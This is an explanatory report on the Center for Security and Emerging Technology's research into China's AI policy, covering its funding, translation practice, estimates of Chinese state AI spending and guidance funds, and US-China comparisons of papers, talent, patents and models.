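# CSET's analysis of China's AI ecosystem and industrial policy

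## What CSET is and how it studies Chinese AI

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organisation in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, in Washington. Its researchers study what new technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI), mean for national and international security, and they write mainly for American policymakers. Much of their work concerns China. For this they use open-source research, which means working from public documents and data rather than secret intelligence. They read what Chinese ministries, newspapers, companies and military buyers publish, mostly in Chinese, and produce translations, studies and datasets from it. They have used these to try to establish how much the Chinese state spends on AI, how Chinese companies and research compare with American ones, and what the Chinese armed forces are buying.

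### Founding, funders and leadership

CSET began in early 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that counts the risks of advanced AI among its causes. In its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), the foundation argued that security officials often care too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents, and that good advice to officials was among the most promising ways to reduce the dangers of AI. It also worried that advice on such a new technology might come too early to be useful, and that attention from a security think tank might lead to premature regulation. This origin fits a little oddly with CSET's later research, much of which measures how far China is ahead or behind. But measuring a race isn't the same as encouraging it, and careful research can lower an alarming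 estimate as well as confirm it.

The foundation placed a good deal of trust in Jason Matheny, the founding director, who had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organisation of the American intelligence agencies. His first colleagues included William Hannas, formerly the main China science and technology analyst at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, and Dewey Murdick, a data scientist who had managed programmes at IARPA. Helen Toner joined after working at Open Philanthropy and then studying the Chinese AI ecosystem in Beijing for a research centre at Oxford.

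Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, which brought its grants to about $102 million. Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, reported that the money would sustain CSET through 2025 (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*). The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation has given less. Two of its grant pages, both titled *Georgetown University*, list $3 million for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity (2022) and $275,000 for general support (2024).

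By 2025 CSET's donors looked different. *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and an individual, Craig Falls, as giving $1 million or more that year. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the Hewlett Foundation are in the next band down. Apple and the defence contractor Leidos each gave between $15,000 and $99,999, and the chipmaker Nvidia gave between $1,000 and $14,999. Open Philanthropy does not appear, but the list covers only gifts made in 2025 and omits whatever remained of earlier grants. Some of these donors have a direct stake in what CSET studies. Nvidia's sales in China, for instance, depend on export rules that CSET's researchers study. Nvidia's gift is unlikely to sway an organisation of CSET's size, but Google.org's is large enough to raise a fair question about influence. CSET says it takes money from parties who respect its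 intellectual independence.

Toner succeeded Murdick on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). CSET still described her as interim in April 2026, but its staff page *Helen Toner* now lists her as Executive Director. She leads about 50 people, and in CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People's Voice*, an excerpt from a magazine interview, she called the data team the core of CSET's model. In her annual report letter, she puts "doubling down on analyzing the U.S. and Chinese tech ecosystems" first among the priorities for 2026, ahead of military and intelligence uses of AI, a new project to map scientific research, and the governance of the most advanced AI systems.

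### The Chinese plans

Chinese leaders publish their aims for AI in official plans, and much of CSET's research on China examines what happens to those aims. In July 2017 the State Council, the executive branch of the central government, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its best-known goal, as summarized in the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*, was for China to become a global AI leader by 2030.

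A newer policy, "AI Plus", is more about using AI than inventing it. The phrase first appeared as a broad slogan in the government's 2024 work report, according to *China is banking on AI as next driver of growth* (2025), an opinion article in the South China Morning Post. The State Council (2025) set out the policy in August 2025 in a set of "opinions", which despite the name are instructions to lower levels of government. They cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society". The State Council also promised to support what these uses need, including better models, data, computing power, open-source software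 and trained people.

The national five-year plan is broader than either, covering the whole economy and much else. Planners once used these documents to run a command economy. The Tony Blair Institute's *What to Expect From China's New Five-Year Plan* describes them today as high-level roadmaps, and notes that the Chinese word for "plan" changed in 2006 from *jihua* to *guihua*, a move from prescription towards guidance. The Communist Party sets its priorities before the National People's Congress, China's parliament, adopts the full outline. The Party's Central Committee adopted its priorities for 2026 to 2030 in October 2025, in the *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), and the Congress adopted the outline on 12 March 2026, as China Daily (2026) reported.

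EUCLERA, an EU technical assistance project, has published an English version of China's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Its part on "Digital China" has one chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, another on using digital and intelligent technologies, and a third on an orderly environment for developing them. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, singles out two priorities in the plan, embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls, mainly in semiconductors.

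The State Council addressed the AI Plus opinions to every province and ministry. It assigned coordination to the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, and told regions and departments to fit the policy to local conditions. Narrower plans followed, including the *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025), which the commission and the National Energy Administration issued for the energy sector, and the "AI + Education" Action Plan for schools and universities. Under the manufacturing plan, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, officials are to select 1,000 "benchmark" enterprises. Chan reports that local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators generate training data for robots. Local governments also sponsor most of the public-private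 investment funds that the next section examines. Because central policy depends on so many ministries, local governments and companies to carry it out, the plans alone are poor evidence of what China has done.

### From document to finding

Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) show most of CSET's procedure in one study, *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*. They began by collecting hundreds of Chinese-language regulations, official statements, audit reports, press articles, interviews, market research reports and blogs, most of them published between November 2014 and November 2020. They chose a range of sources because officials, investors, fund managers and outside researchers see the same fund from different positions and have different reasons to talk about it. They printed long translated excerpts in an appendix and gave archived links for many of the originals, so a reader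 of Chinese can check the wording even after a web page has disappeared.

CSET also translates whole documents and publishes them separately. Each translation begins by listing the Chinese title, the issuing body, the source and an archived copy. An outside firm, Etcetera Language Group, translated the AI Plus opinions, and Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, edited the English text. The translation is dated 24 September 2025, about four weeks after the Chinese release. Notes mark places where the translator had to choose between English words. For example, the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" (protection from accidents) and "security" (protection from deliberate harm), so the translator has to pick one or write both. References to "AI safety" in the English text therefore reflect the translator's judgement as well as the State Council's views.

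CSET sometimes translates documents that already have an official English version. Xinhua, the state news agency, published an English version of the Party's five-year proposal in October 2025, but CSET made its own because its translation manager thought Xinhua's glossed over much of the nuance. CSET's translation of the proposal reads, "Relationships between great powers drive the international situation", while EUCLERA's translation of the corresponding sentence in the later outline reads, "Relations between major countries have an important bearing on the international landscape". The two Chinese texts may differ slightly, but an American official would probably take the first as a blunter view of rivalry than the second. Careful translation takes time, and CSET's annotated version of the proposal is dated 13 February 2026, more than three months after Xinhua's and only four weeks before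 the parliament voted on the outline. CSET is not always as careful with its introductions. The one on its web page places the proposal at the Central Committee's Fifth Plenum, while the translated text beneath it has the Fourth.

Luong and colleagues sorted their sources into three grades, a scheme inspired by Alice Miller's work on Chinese media. Authoritative sources state the official position and include ministries, the National Audit Office and the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. Quasi-authoritative sources interpret that position and keep in line with it. They include newspapers under Party supervision, journals with state sponsors and one state-backed venture capital firm. The non-authoritative sources are private research companies, consultants, and news outlets such as Caixin, whose writers often give a franker account of how a policy is working.

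A source is called "authoritative" because of who issued it, so its claims may still be inaccurate. When the State Council's opinions say that smart devices and AI agents should pass a 70 per cent penetration rate by 2027, they are excellent evidence of the target, since publishing it makes it policy, but no evidence that it will be met. The opinions also do not define the rate. If a ministry announced in 2027 that the country had passed 70 per cent, the announcement would be just as authoritative and could still be false. Officials who report on a target set by their superiors have an obvious motive to report success. Luong and colleagues warn that official sources often lack concrete detail and may present a "sanitized" view of conditions on the ground, and that provincial officials sometimes carry out their own version of central guidelines.

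Conversely, the study's count of guidance funds and the money they had raised comes from Zero2IPO, a private research company in the lowest grade. The top grade includes both auditors, whose job is to check public accounts, and a newspaper whose job is to convey the Party's line. The grades therefore help an analyst identify whose view a document represents, but the analyst has to work out case by case how the writer got the information and what the writer stands to gain.

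Close reading works for hundreds of documents but not tens of thousands, so CSET's researchers build datasets to answer questions of quantity. They gather large numbers of similar records, such as research papers, company listings or the purchasing notices of the People's Liberation Army, and sort them all by the same rules so that they can count and compare them. Most of the risk lies in these rules, because the results depend heavily on which papers or contracts the researchers count as "AI".

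Some CSET studies also give a level of confidence in their findings, much as intelligence analysts do, to describe the quality of the evidence. "Low confidence" in an estimate of several billion dollars means that the sources are limited or the assumptions weak, and that new documents could change the figure substantially. It does not mean that the true number is likely to be small. This matters most for CSET's early estimate of Chinese state spending on AI, where the confidence level is as much a part of the result as the figure.

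### A translation before Congress

People not involved in CSET's research also use its translations. On 16 April 2026 Chan testified before the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, at a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". In his written statement he argued that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. He cited two programmes as evidence and linked to an English translation for each. The translation of the 2017 plan came from DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, and the one for AI Plus was on CSET's page on the State Council opinions.

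The translation partly supports him. The opinions deal at length with farms, factories, hospitals and city services, and their numerical targets concern adoption. But that focus is to be expected in a policy about adoption, and it doesn't show what other Chinese programmes are for. Some of CSET's analysts read Chinese intentions quite differently. In its annual report, CSET credits its Peer Watch team with several reports showing that China is "aggressively pursuing artificial general intelligence", and quotes Hannas and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang on the several distinct routes to AGI they see Chinese researchers taking. Hannas and Chang could also cite the AI Plus opinions, in which the State Council promises to support "multi-path technology exploration" in basic AI research. The opinions never mention AGI, so neither reading can rest on the translation alone.

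## How much the Chinese state spends on AI

In July 2018 General VeraLinn Jamieson of the US Air Force said that China had spent an estimated $12 billion on "artificial intelligence systems" in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not say whether this was government or private money, or how much of it went to research, and the method behind the estimate was not public. Commentators still treated it as public research spending. In 2019, for example, an opinion article in The Hill compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research. MIT Technology Review wrote that the number "floats around Washington" and blamed it for feeding a fear that the United States was badly losing an AI arms race.

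In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) tested the claim that the Chinese government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research and development (R&D). They concluded that it had probably spent a few billion dollars in 2018, and at most close to 10 billion.

### The estimate for 2018

China's finance ministry publishes no budget line for AI, so Acharya and Arnold estimated AI spending from the ministry's figures for science and technology. Central and local governments together spent 832.7 billion RMB ($120.7 billion) on science and technology in 2018, and the ministry reports how much of this went to basic research, applied research and experimental development (turning research into working products). For each of these three categories, Acharya and Arnold found a large programme that funds the same kind of work and publicly describes its projects,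 estimated what share of it concerned AI, and multiplied the category's total by that share.

For basic research, they searched the titles and abstracts of 2018 grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder of such work. Terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" turned up 1,268 grants, worth 3.1 per cent of the money. The foundation's figures for its main programme gave 1.2 per cent for AI alone and 3.2 per cent for AI and automation together. The results of the two methods are similar enough to support a range of 1 to 3 per cent.

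Spending on applied research was harder to estimate because Acharya and Arnold had no reliable data on what the National Key R&D Programs, which fund work on practical problems, had actually spent. They relied instead on the programmes' calls for proposals, 40 of which described 594 sub-projects. Of these, 22 met a strict standard that required a mention of AI, intelligent systems or an AI method, and 85 met a looser one that also accepted words like "smart" and "robot". The calls gave no budgets for individual sub-projects, so Acharya and Arnold split each programme's money equally among them and estimated AI's share of the funding at 3 to 13 per cent. They then lowered the top figure to 10 per cent because many of the "smart" projects would spend heavily on hardware and little on AI.

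China does not publish a military research budget, but the finance ministry's science total for 2018 includes 308.8 billion RMB that it does not assign to any budget line. In earlier work, the scholars Yutao Sun and Cong Cao treated such unexplained money as military and estimated that a little under 60 per cent of it was R&D. On that estimate, China spent about 185 billion RMB on defence research in 2018 if all the unexplained money was military. Acharya and Arnold had no data on the share spent on AI, so they assumed that the armed forces were about as interested in AI as the civilian agencies and used 1 to 10 per cent.

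| Kind of research | All spending in 2018 (billion RMB) | Share for AI | AI spending (billion RMB) | Authors' certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 | Low to moderate |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 | Low |
| Defence | At most 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 | Very low |
| Total | | | About 13.5–57.5 ($2.0–8.4 billion) | Very low |

The defence row has the least evidence behind it, because both the amount of money and the AI share are guesses. Its lower figure of 1.8 billion RMB isn't a true minimum, because it is 1 per cent of 185 billion and so assumes that all the unexplained money was military, which Acharya and Arnold think highly unlikely. But the total depends most on the percentages assumed in the row above, for applied research and development, which makes up about four-fifths of the low total and nearly two-thirds of the high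 one. Those percentages come from calls worth 13.6 billion RMB, less than 4 per cent of the spending to which they were applied. The calls also ran from October 2018 to August 2019, mostly after the year in question. Acharya and Arnold call this step "admittedly crude", and ask readers to take only the order of magnitude from the total and not to cite individual rows on their own.

Although this sum is shaky, the larger figures are probably wrong, mostly because the whole research budget was too small. The three published research lines came to 436.7 billion RMB, or $63.3 billion. To spend even $20 billion on AI, the government would have had to either devote about a third of that to one technology, while also paying for aircraft, medicine, energy and everything else, or hide a great deal of research spending. Acharya and Arnold think hiding it is unlikely, since Chinese officials were under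 pressure to raise R&D spending and had more reason to overreport. This argument hardly depends on the keyword searches, and it justifies their "moderate to high confidence" that the larger figures are wrong. It doesn't show that Jamieson was wrong, because she may have been counting private spending and equipment purchases.

For the United States, CSET cites nearly $1 billion of AI research planned by civilian agencies for the 2020 fiscal year and about $4 billion by the Defense Department. The total, about $5 billion, is in the middle of the range for China. But the two countries' figures cover different years and use different definitions of AI, so they don't show which government spent more.

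### A stricter count

Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, tried to measure Chinese and American government spending by the same rules. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government. They used the definition by which American agencies report their civilian AI research, which counts a project only if AI is its main subject, so a robot that uses machine vision goes under robotics.

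In the Key R&D Programs, a keyword search found 61 projects, but after reading the descriptions, Colvin and colleagues judged only 11 to be mainly about AI. Those 11 accounted for 0.7 per cent of the programs' funding, compared with CSET's estimate of 3 to 13 per cent. For the Natural Science Foundation, the two teams roughly agree, at about 1 per cent. After adding part of a separate state "megaproject" on AI, Colvin's team identified $138 million of Chinese civilian AI research in 2018, which they present as a lower bound.

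Using 0.7 per cent instead of 3 to 10 per cent in CSET's calculation would reduce the figure in the applied row from at least 11 billion RMB to about 2.6 billion, less than $400 million. Colvin and colleagues would not accept that calculation either. The two programmes that both teams studied account for only about 10 per cent of Chinese civilian government R&D, and both teams chose them knowing that they funded AI, so there is little reason to think that a similar share of the other 90 per cent goes to AI. Colvin and colleagues conclude that nobody can make a credible national estimate from public data.

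They are probably right about the point estimate, and CSET's range is best read as showing what plausible assumptions lead to. The stricter definition leaves out robots and self-driving cars that most people would call AI. In the United States, it captures only about two-thirds of the federal government's civilian AI research. But a closer reading of the projects lowered the number, moving it further from $70 billion.

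### How guidance funds work

Some of the largest figures in the American debate came from outside China's research budget. In 2018 the city of Tianjin announced a fund of about $15 billion for AI, and American journalists compared it with what the federal government spends on AI research. The $15 billion was a target, and there was no indication that Tianjin would spend it in one year or on research. Shanghai announced a fund of similar size, which began work in August 2019 with a tenth of the announced amount.

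Guidance funds are the public-private investment funds that Luong and colleagues studied in 2021. A central, provincial or city agency creates the fund, sets a fundraising target and pays in part of it from its own budget. It tries to raise the rest, usually 70 to 80 per cent, from outside investors, whose money is called "social capital" in Chinese documents. Most funds have the same legal structure as investment funds elsewhere, with a general partner that chooses the investments and limited partners that supply money and share the gains or losses. The general partner may be a professional manager, a state investment company or a body that the agency set up itself. To attract investors, the agency may give up some of its return or agree to bear their losses. Some funds buy shares in companies directly, while others invest in smaller "sub-funds" that buy the shares.

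By early 2020 there were 1,741 such funds, with a combined target of 11 trillion RMB ($1.55 trillion). They had raised 4.76 trillion RMB ($672 billion), or 43 per cent of that target. An estimate based on the targets would therefore be more than twice the amount raised.

The funds did not always invest the money they did raise. China's National Audit Office reported that by the end of 2014, guidance funds in 14 provinces had not used 84 per cent of the venture capital they had raised since 2009. It later checked 36 funds in 11 provinces and found that six had never made an outside investment. One reason was a shortage of suitable companies. According to the research firm Zero2IPO, many regions had rushed to set up AI funds although they had few AI companies to invest in.

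"Social capital" also sounds more private than it is. Auditors in Shandong province found that the government and provincial state-owned enterprises had supplied about 80 per cent of the money in four funds. The best-known example is the national chip fund, or "Big Fund", which the central government launched in 2014 to build up the semiconductor industry. In its first phase the Ministry of Finance held about 26 per cent and the investment arm of the China Development Bank 23 per cent. The state tobacco company held another 14 per cent, and no private capital took part at all. (Acharya and Arnold point out that the Big Fund is really a direct investment vehicle of the central government, although other researchers count it as a guidance fund.)

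In CSET's translation of a 2016 audit of 235 funds, "only 15% of funds in place actually raised social capital", which suggests that 85 per cent of the funds attracted no outside money. Wei, Ang and Jia, in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, take the same audit to mean that private capital made up 15 per cent of the money raised. Their reading seems more likely, because "funds" in English can mean either investment vehicles or cash, and "in place" fits cash better. Even so, 15 per cent is a poor result for a model that aims to get most of its money from outside.

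Guidance funds were supposed to help young companies that banks and private investors avoid, but officials who are held responsible for losing state money have good reason to choose safer companies over promising ones. A state financial newspaper reported in 2018 that only about a quarter of the funds' investments were at the seed or start-up stage, while 31 per cent were in mature companies.

Luong and colleagues still warn against dismissing the fund model. Even if the funds waste a lot of money, they think the model is very likely better than what Chinese governments did before, which was to give subsidies to companies that officials favoured. A fund manager who shares in the profits has some reason to turn down a bad project, and the funds can wait longer for a return than most private investors. Officials in Weifang set up a fund around one local company that had developed an eight-speed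 car gearbox but could not afford to mass-produce it. Luong and colleagues also found some well-run funds that raised money from private investors and reported high returns. Elsewhere, governments had brought in professional managers or relaxed rules that forced funds to invest locally. Much of this evidence comes from fund managers and city officials praising their own work, but the comparison with subsidies doesn't depend on it.

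### What the funds put into AI

Acharya and Arnold had already estimated how much of this money reached AI in 2018. They picked 48 funds that appeared to focus on AI or other advanced technology, with targets totalling $628 billion. Public reports suggested that guidance funds had raised no more than a third of their targets, so the 48 funds would have raised at most $209 billion. The Big Fund had invested about a fifth of its capital each year, which was unusually fast. At that rate, the 48 funds would have invested about $40 billion in 2018. Acharya and Arnold assumed that 5 to 20 per cent of this went to AI, about twice the share they had found in the research programmes, which gives $2–8 billion.

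CSET left guidance fund investments out of its research estimate because a guidance fund buys a stake in a company, and the company can spend the money on salaries, factories or advertising. A fair comparison that included these investments would also have to include private investment in American AI companies, and CSET expected that to favour the United States.

Colvin and colleagues reasoned that guidance funds could not have put more than about $6 billion into Chinese AI start-ups in 2018, because that was the total from investors of every kind. A later study, *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* by Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), suggests a higher figure. They combined investment databases with company registration records and traced money from 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of other funds. They give a total of $912 billion by mid-2023, with 23 per cent of investment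 going to AI firms. That would be about $210 billion over the decade, or $21 billion a year.

This probably overstates the money that went into AI. The economists' category of AI firms covers 1.4 million companies, and they count an investment in any of them in full. They also describe the $912 billion in one place as money invested and in another as the funds' total capital, and it is close to the $940 billion that CSET later reported the funds had raised. Still, Acharya and Arnold meant $8 billion as a generous ceiling, and it is much less certain than their ceiling for research spending. No fixed budget rules out a larger number, and the total depends heavily on which companies count as AI.

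### The funds since 2021

Wei and colleagues confirmed most of CSET's criticisms in a 2023 paper in The China Quarterly. Of the 1,849 guidance funds in existence by 2021, only 26 per cent had reached their target, and only 34 per cent had made any recorded investment. Funds in the richer eastern provinces did much better than those in the north-east. In Guizhou, one of China's poorest provinces, the city of Guiyang helped set up a big data fund in 2016, under an ambitious governor. The governor changed posts the next year, and by 2021 the fund had no recorded investments.

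Both studies took their counts from Zero2IPO, so their agreement is less independent than it seems. Wei and colleagues acknowledge gaps in Zero2IPO's database. Beraja and colleagues found that 82 per cent of government funds' transactions passed through intermediate funds, which makes the transactions easy to miss, so some of the apparently idle funds may have been active. The Big Fund was certainly active. It raised 138.7 billion RMB against a target of 120 billion, and Wei and colleagues count it among the most successful funds. The government added a second phase of 204 billion RMB in 2019 and a third phase of 344 billion RMB in 2024.

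Luong and colleagues had listed signs of whether the funds were improving, and there is now evidence on several of them. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that at the end of 2024 the funds, excluding infrastructure funds, had commitments of 6.44 trillion RMB against a target of 10.39 trillion. That is 62 per cent of the target, up from 43, although the committed money may not all have been paid in. Governments have also begun to close inactive funds. Shenzhen shut 19 such sub-funds in 2021 and took back 5.72 billion RMB.

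The trend in private money is worse. Foreign investors have mostly left, and in 2024 state capital made up 82 per cent of new contributions to Chinese venture funds. New national funds do aim at young companies. The industry and finance ministries set up a 60 billion RMB ($8.2 billion) AI fund in January 2025, and later that year the central government launched a 100 billion RMB venture fund for AI, chips and other priority sectors. But Wang, who interviewed investors in China, found that the national funds' long time horizons tend to be lost as the money passes down to companies. A national fund may be able to wait 15 or 20 years, but it invests through local officials who change posts every three to five years, and through private managers whose contracts often force a company to buy back its shares if it misses a target. In a RAND study, *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*,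 DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) also found corruption, short-termism and local restrictions in the local funds.

Some evidence suggests that the funds have worked despite this. Beraja and colleagues found that AI firms with government investment had initially produced less software than those with private investment, but then increased their output faster. Where a firm had both kinds of investor, the government had invested first in 71 per cent of cases, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the study. This could mean that state money attracts private money, or that government funds are good at choosing firms that would have grown anyway. The Stanford summary says it is unclear whether the innovation was worth the cost. Wang thinks the waste and the success are connected, citing electric vehicles, where state money drew in some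 500 companies, about 400 of them closed, and the survivors became very competitive abroad. AI may follow the same course, but a single industry is weak evidence that it will.

According to DiPippo and colleagues, the Chinese state relied less on direct spending and more on guidance funds, cheap credit, tax breaks and orders to buy Chinese products as local budgets tightened after about 2021. Acharya and Arnold's 2019 estimate covers research spending in the public budget, so repeating their method now would miss a growing part of state support for AI.

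Recent estimates of total spending are far higher. Bank of America reportedly expected Chinese capital spending on AI of 600–700 billion RMB in 2025, with up to 400 billion (about $55 billion) from the government. These figures come from Meta-Guide, a secondary website that seems to get the size of the national AI fund wrong, so they may be unreliable. They also cover capital spending, such as data centres and chips, so they neither confirm nor refute an estimate of research spending in 2018. If they are accurate, total state support for AI could now be "tens of billions of dollars", although that description was wrong for public research in 2018.

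### Who took up the lower figure

The press reported CSET's estimate within days. South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* included Acharya and Arnold's levels of confidence. MIT Technology Review used the estimate to argue that Washington was exaggerating the threat, and later corrected its article to be more careful about the military part of the estimate, where CSET's evidence was weakest. TNW (2019), a technology news site, wrote that, according to the study, China was "probably outspending the US on overall AI research". Acharya and Arnold had written only that the two countries' spending was of the same order of magnitude.

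There is much less evidence that the study changed officials' minds. A month before it came out, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a government-commissioned panel, had declared that China was investing more in AI than the United States. Neither the South China Morning Post nor MIT Technology Review quoted an official who accepted the lower number. The closest the study came to official attention was when Colvin and colleagues checked CSET's percentages under a government contract and published their own two months later. Researchers continued to cite the estimate, though in a changed form. In 2024, Beraja and colleagues cited it for government investment of "up to US$10 billion" in 2018, the most that Acharya and Arnold had thought plausible.

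## Chinese AI companies and research compared with American ones

Besides studying state spending on AI, CSET tries to measure results by counting research papers, doctorates, patents and companies' staff. Which country leads depends a good deal on the measure. China produces more papers and patents and trains more scientists, while American companies have the strongest models and far more computing power.

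### Papers, doctorates and companies

Papers are the easiest to count. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory keeps a large collection of scholarly records for this purpose and offers the data through free online tools. Because many papers have little effect, analysts often look only at the most cited ones. *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* (2022), by Ashwin Acharya and Brian Dunn for CSET, found that Chinese researchers were approaching the American share of highly cited AI papers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, China leads in both publications and citations, and the number of Chinese papers among the 100 most cited in AI rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

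A hundred papers is a small sample, and many papers have authors in both countries. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025), which uses the Observatory's data, reports that researchers in China and the United States wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries. If an analyst credits each joint paper to both countries, more cooperation raises both totals without moving either country ahead.

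Paper counts also miss much of the work at the leading American companies. Companies produced over 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about how they trained several of their largest systems. A laboratory gets no citations for methods it keeps secret. Most of the leading Chinese laboratories publish more, so paper and citation counts probably overstate China's standing relative to the United States. The ranking reverses for notable models, of which the United States produced 50 and China 30 in 2025.

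CSET's main study of doctorates, *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (2021), by Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues, used enrolment figures to project that by 2025 Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 doctorates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. The ratio would be more than three to one if international students were excluded from the American total, but that comparison is less useful because many of them stay and work in the United States after graduating. The projection covers all of science and engineering, not only AI, and doesn't measure the quality of the training. China also has about four times as many people, so American universities would still award roughly twice as many doctorates per head.

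An AI degree does not guarantee a suitable job in China. In testimony to a congressional advisory body, Ngor Luong, then a CSET analyst, cited an estimate that China had only a tenth of the AI workers it needed (Luong, 2024, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). Yet she and two CSET colleagues had found that AI graduates in provinces such as Shandong and Henan might struggle to find work nearby, because local employers wanted so few of them.

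The Observatory's company tracker, PARAT, compares the papers, patents and AI staff of individual companies around the world. Each measure has a different weakness for Chinese companies. Staff estimates rely on online professional profiles, and LinkedIn no longer operates in mainland China, so Chinese workforces are likely to look smaller than they are. Luong calculated from CSET's data that leading Chinese technology companies wrote about half of their English-language AI papers with foreign researchers between 2019 and 2023. She warned that the data leave out most papers published only in Chinese, so the share across all their AI papers is probably lower.

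A comparison of companies covers more of America's AI patents than of China's. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents, but Still Learns More*, a Stanford summary of a 2026 study, reports that a handful of large private firms dominate American AI patenting, while Chinese universities and state-owned enterprises hold many of China's patents. The study also found that stock markets in both countries value AI patents more highly than other patents, even when a Chinese state-owned enterprise holds them. This is evidence against the common view that most Chinese patents are worthless. But Chinese inventors cite American frontier research far more than American inventors cite China's.

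It isn't always clear what counts as a company's own research. China's State Key Laboratories receive steady government funding for strategic research, and by July 2022 companies such as iFlytek, Huawei and ZTE were running nearly 40 per cent of the 469 known labs.

Even a count of AI models depends on what counts as a model. Luong has since joined the commission's staff. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) used a database kept by the research group Epoch AI to count "open" models, which anyone can download and adapt, and found 337 Chinese and 622 American ones by the end of 2025. The Chinese government had announced in July 2025 that China had released 1,509 and overtaken the United States. Some trackers count every adapted version of an existing model as a new one, which raises the total for a country whose developers adapt many models.

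### Several routes to general AI

Comparisons like these are less useful if the two countries are trying to build different things. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, the CSET analysts who think China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), believe the two countries have partly different goals. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), which they wrote with two colleagues, examines what leading Chinese scientists think of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Many of them doubt that LLMs alone will lead to general intelligence. Hannas and his colleagues argue that Western companies have invested heavily in LLMs and would be badly placed if LLMs fell short, whereas China also funds other approaches, some of them modelled on the brain.

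CSET's *China’s Embodied AI* (December 2025), by Hannas, Chang, Valentin Weber and Daniel Chou, covers one of these other approaches. Embodied AI works through robots and other machines. Its supporters think that intelligence develops as a body and a brain interact with real or simulated surroundings, and that text alone can't supply this experience. China's national and local governments support embodied AI, and several coastal cities and provinces now have large centres for it, linked to top universities and technology firms. Even if robots never lead to AGI, China could still benefit from using them in factories. Hannas and his colleagues recommend that the United States and its allies watch Chinese progress more closely, test Chinese claims against common benchmarks, and consider approaches to AGI other than ever-larger LLMs.

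There is good evidence that important people in China hold this view. Mu-ming Poo, who directs the Chinese Academy of Sciences' neuroscience institute, argues that LLMs must interact with the physical world before they can form a working model of it. The draft of the latest five-year plan included the goal to "explore development pathways for general artificial intelligence" and listed embodied AI among the areas. None of this shows that the approach works, and scientists who run institutes have an interest in promoting their own fields. CSET also counted only a modest amount of research. Tsinghua University, the leader in China, published 43 papers on embodied AI between 2022 and September 2025, and had set up 18 companies by 2025.

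Progress in LLMs is also partly progress in embodied AI, so the contrast between the two is weaker than it first appears. In a paper from Tsinghua that Luong describes, an LLM serves as the robot's reasoning system. It interprets images, sound and instructions, breaks the task into steps and turns them into actions. Shanghai AI Lab built a robot control model from one of Alibaba's LLMs. A country that fell far behind in LLMs would therefore probably struggle with embodied AI.

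The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai all build large models near the frontier. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in the Arena ranking, according to Stanford figures quoted by Futurism. Hannas and his colleagues cite the "known issues with abstraction and reasoning" of LLMs as a reason to look for alternatives. But in December 2025, the month their report came out, DeepSeek released an LLM that reached gold-medal standard on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

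Translation is another difficulty, because the Chinese term for "general artificial intelligence" refers to broadly capable AI and does not necessarily mean AI that equals a human, as Hannas himself pointed out in an earlier CSET study. Chinese officials who use it may only want software that can do many jobs in a factory. China may also be interested in alternatives simply because its developers lack chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese emphasis both to such constraints and to government policy, and Luong leaves open whether China prefers its approach or had to adopt it. Even so, CSET is right on the narrower point that a comparison of chatbots leaves out robots, into which China has put a lot of effort. There is much less evidence that China has found a separate route to AGI.

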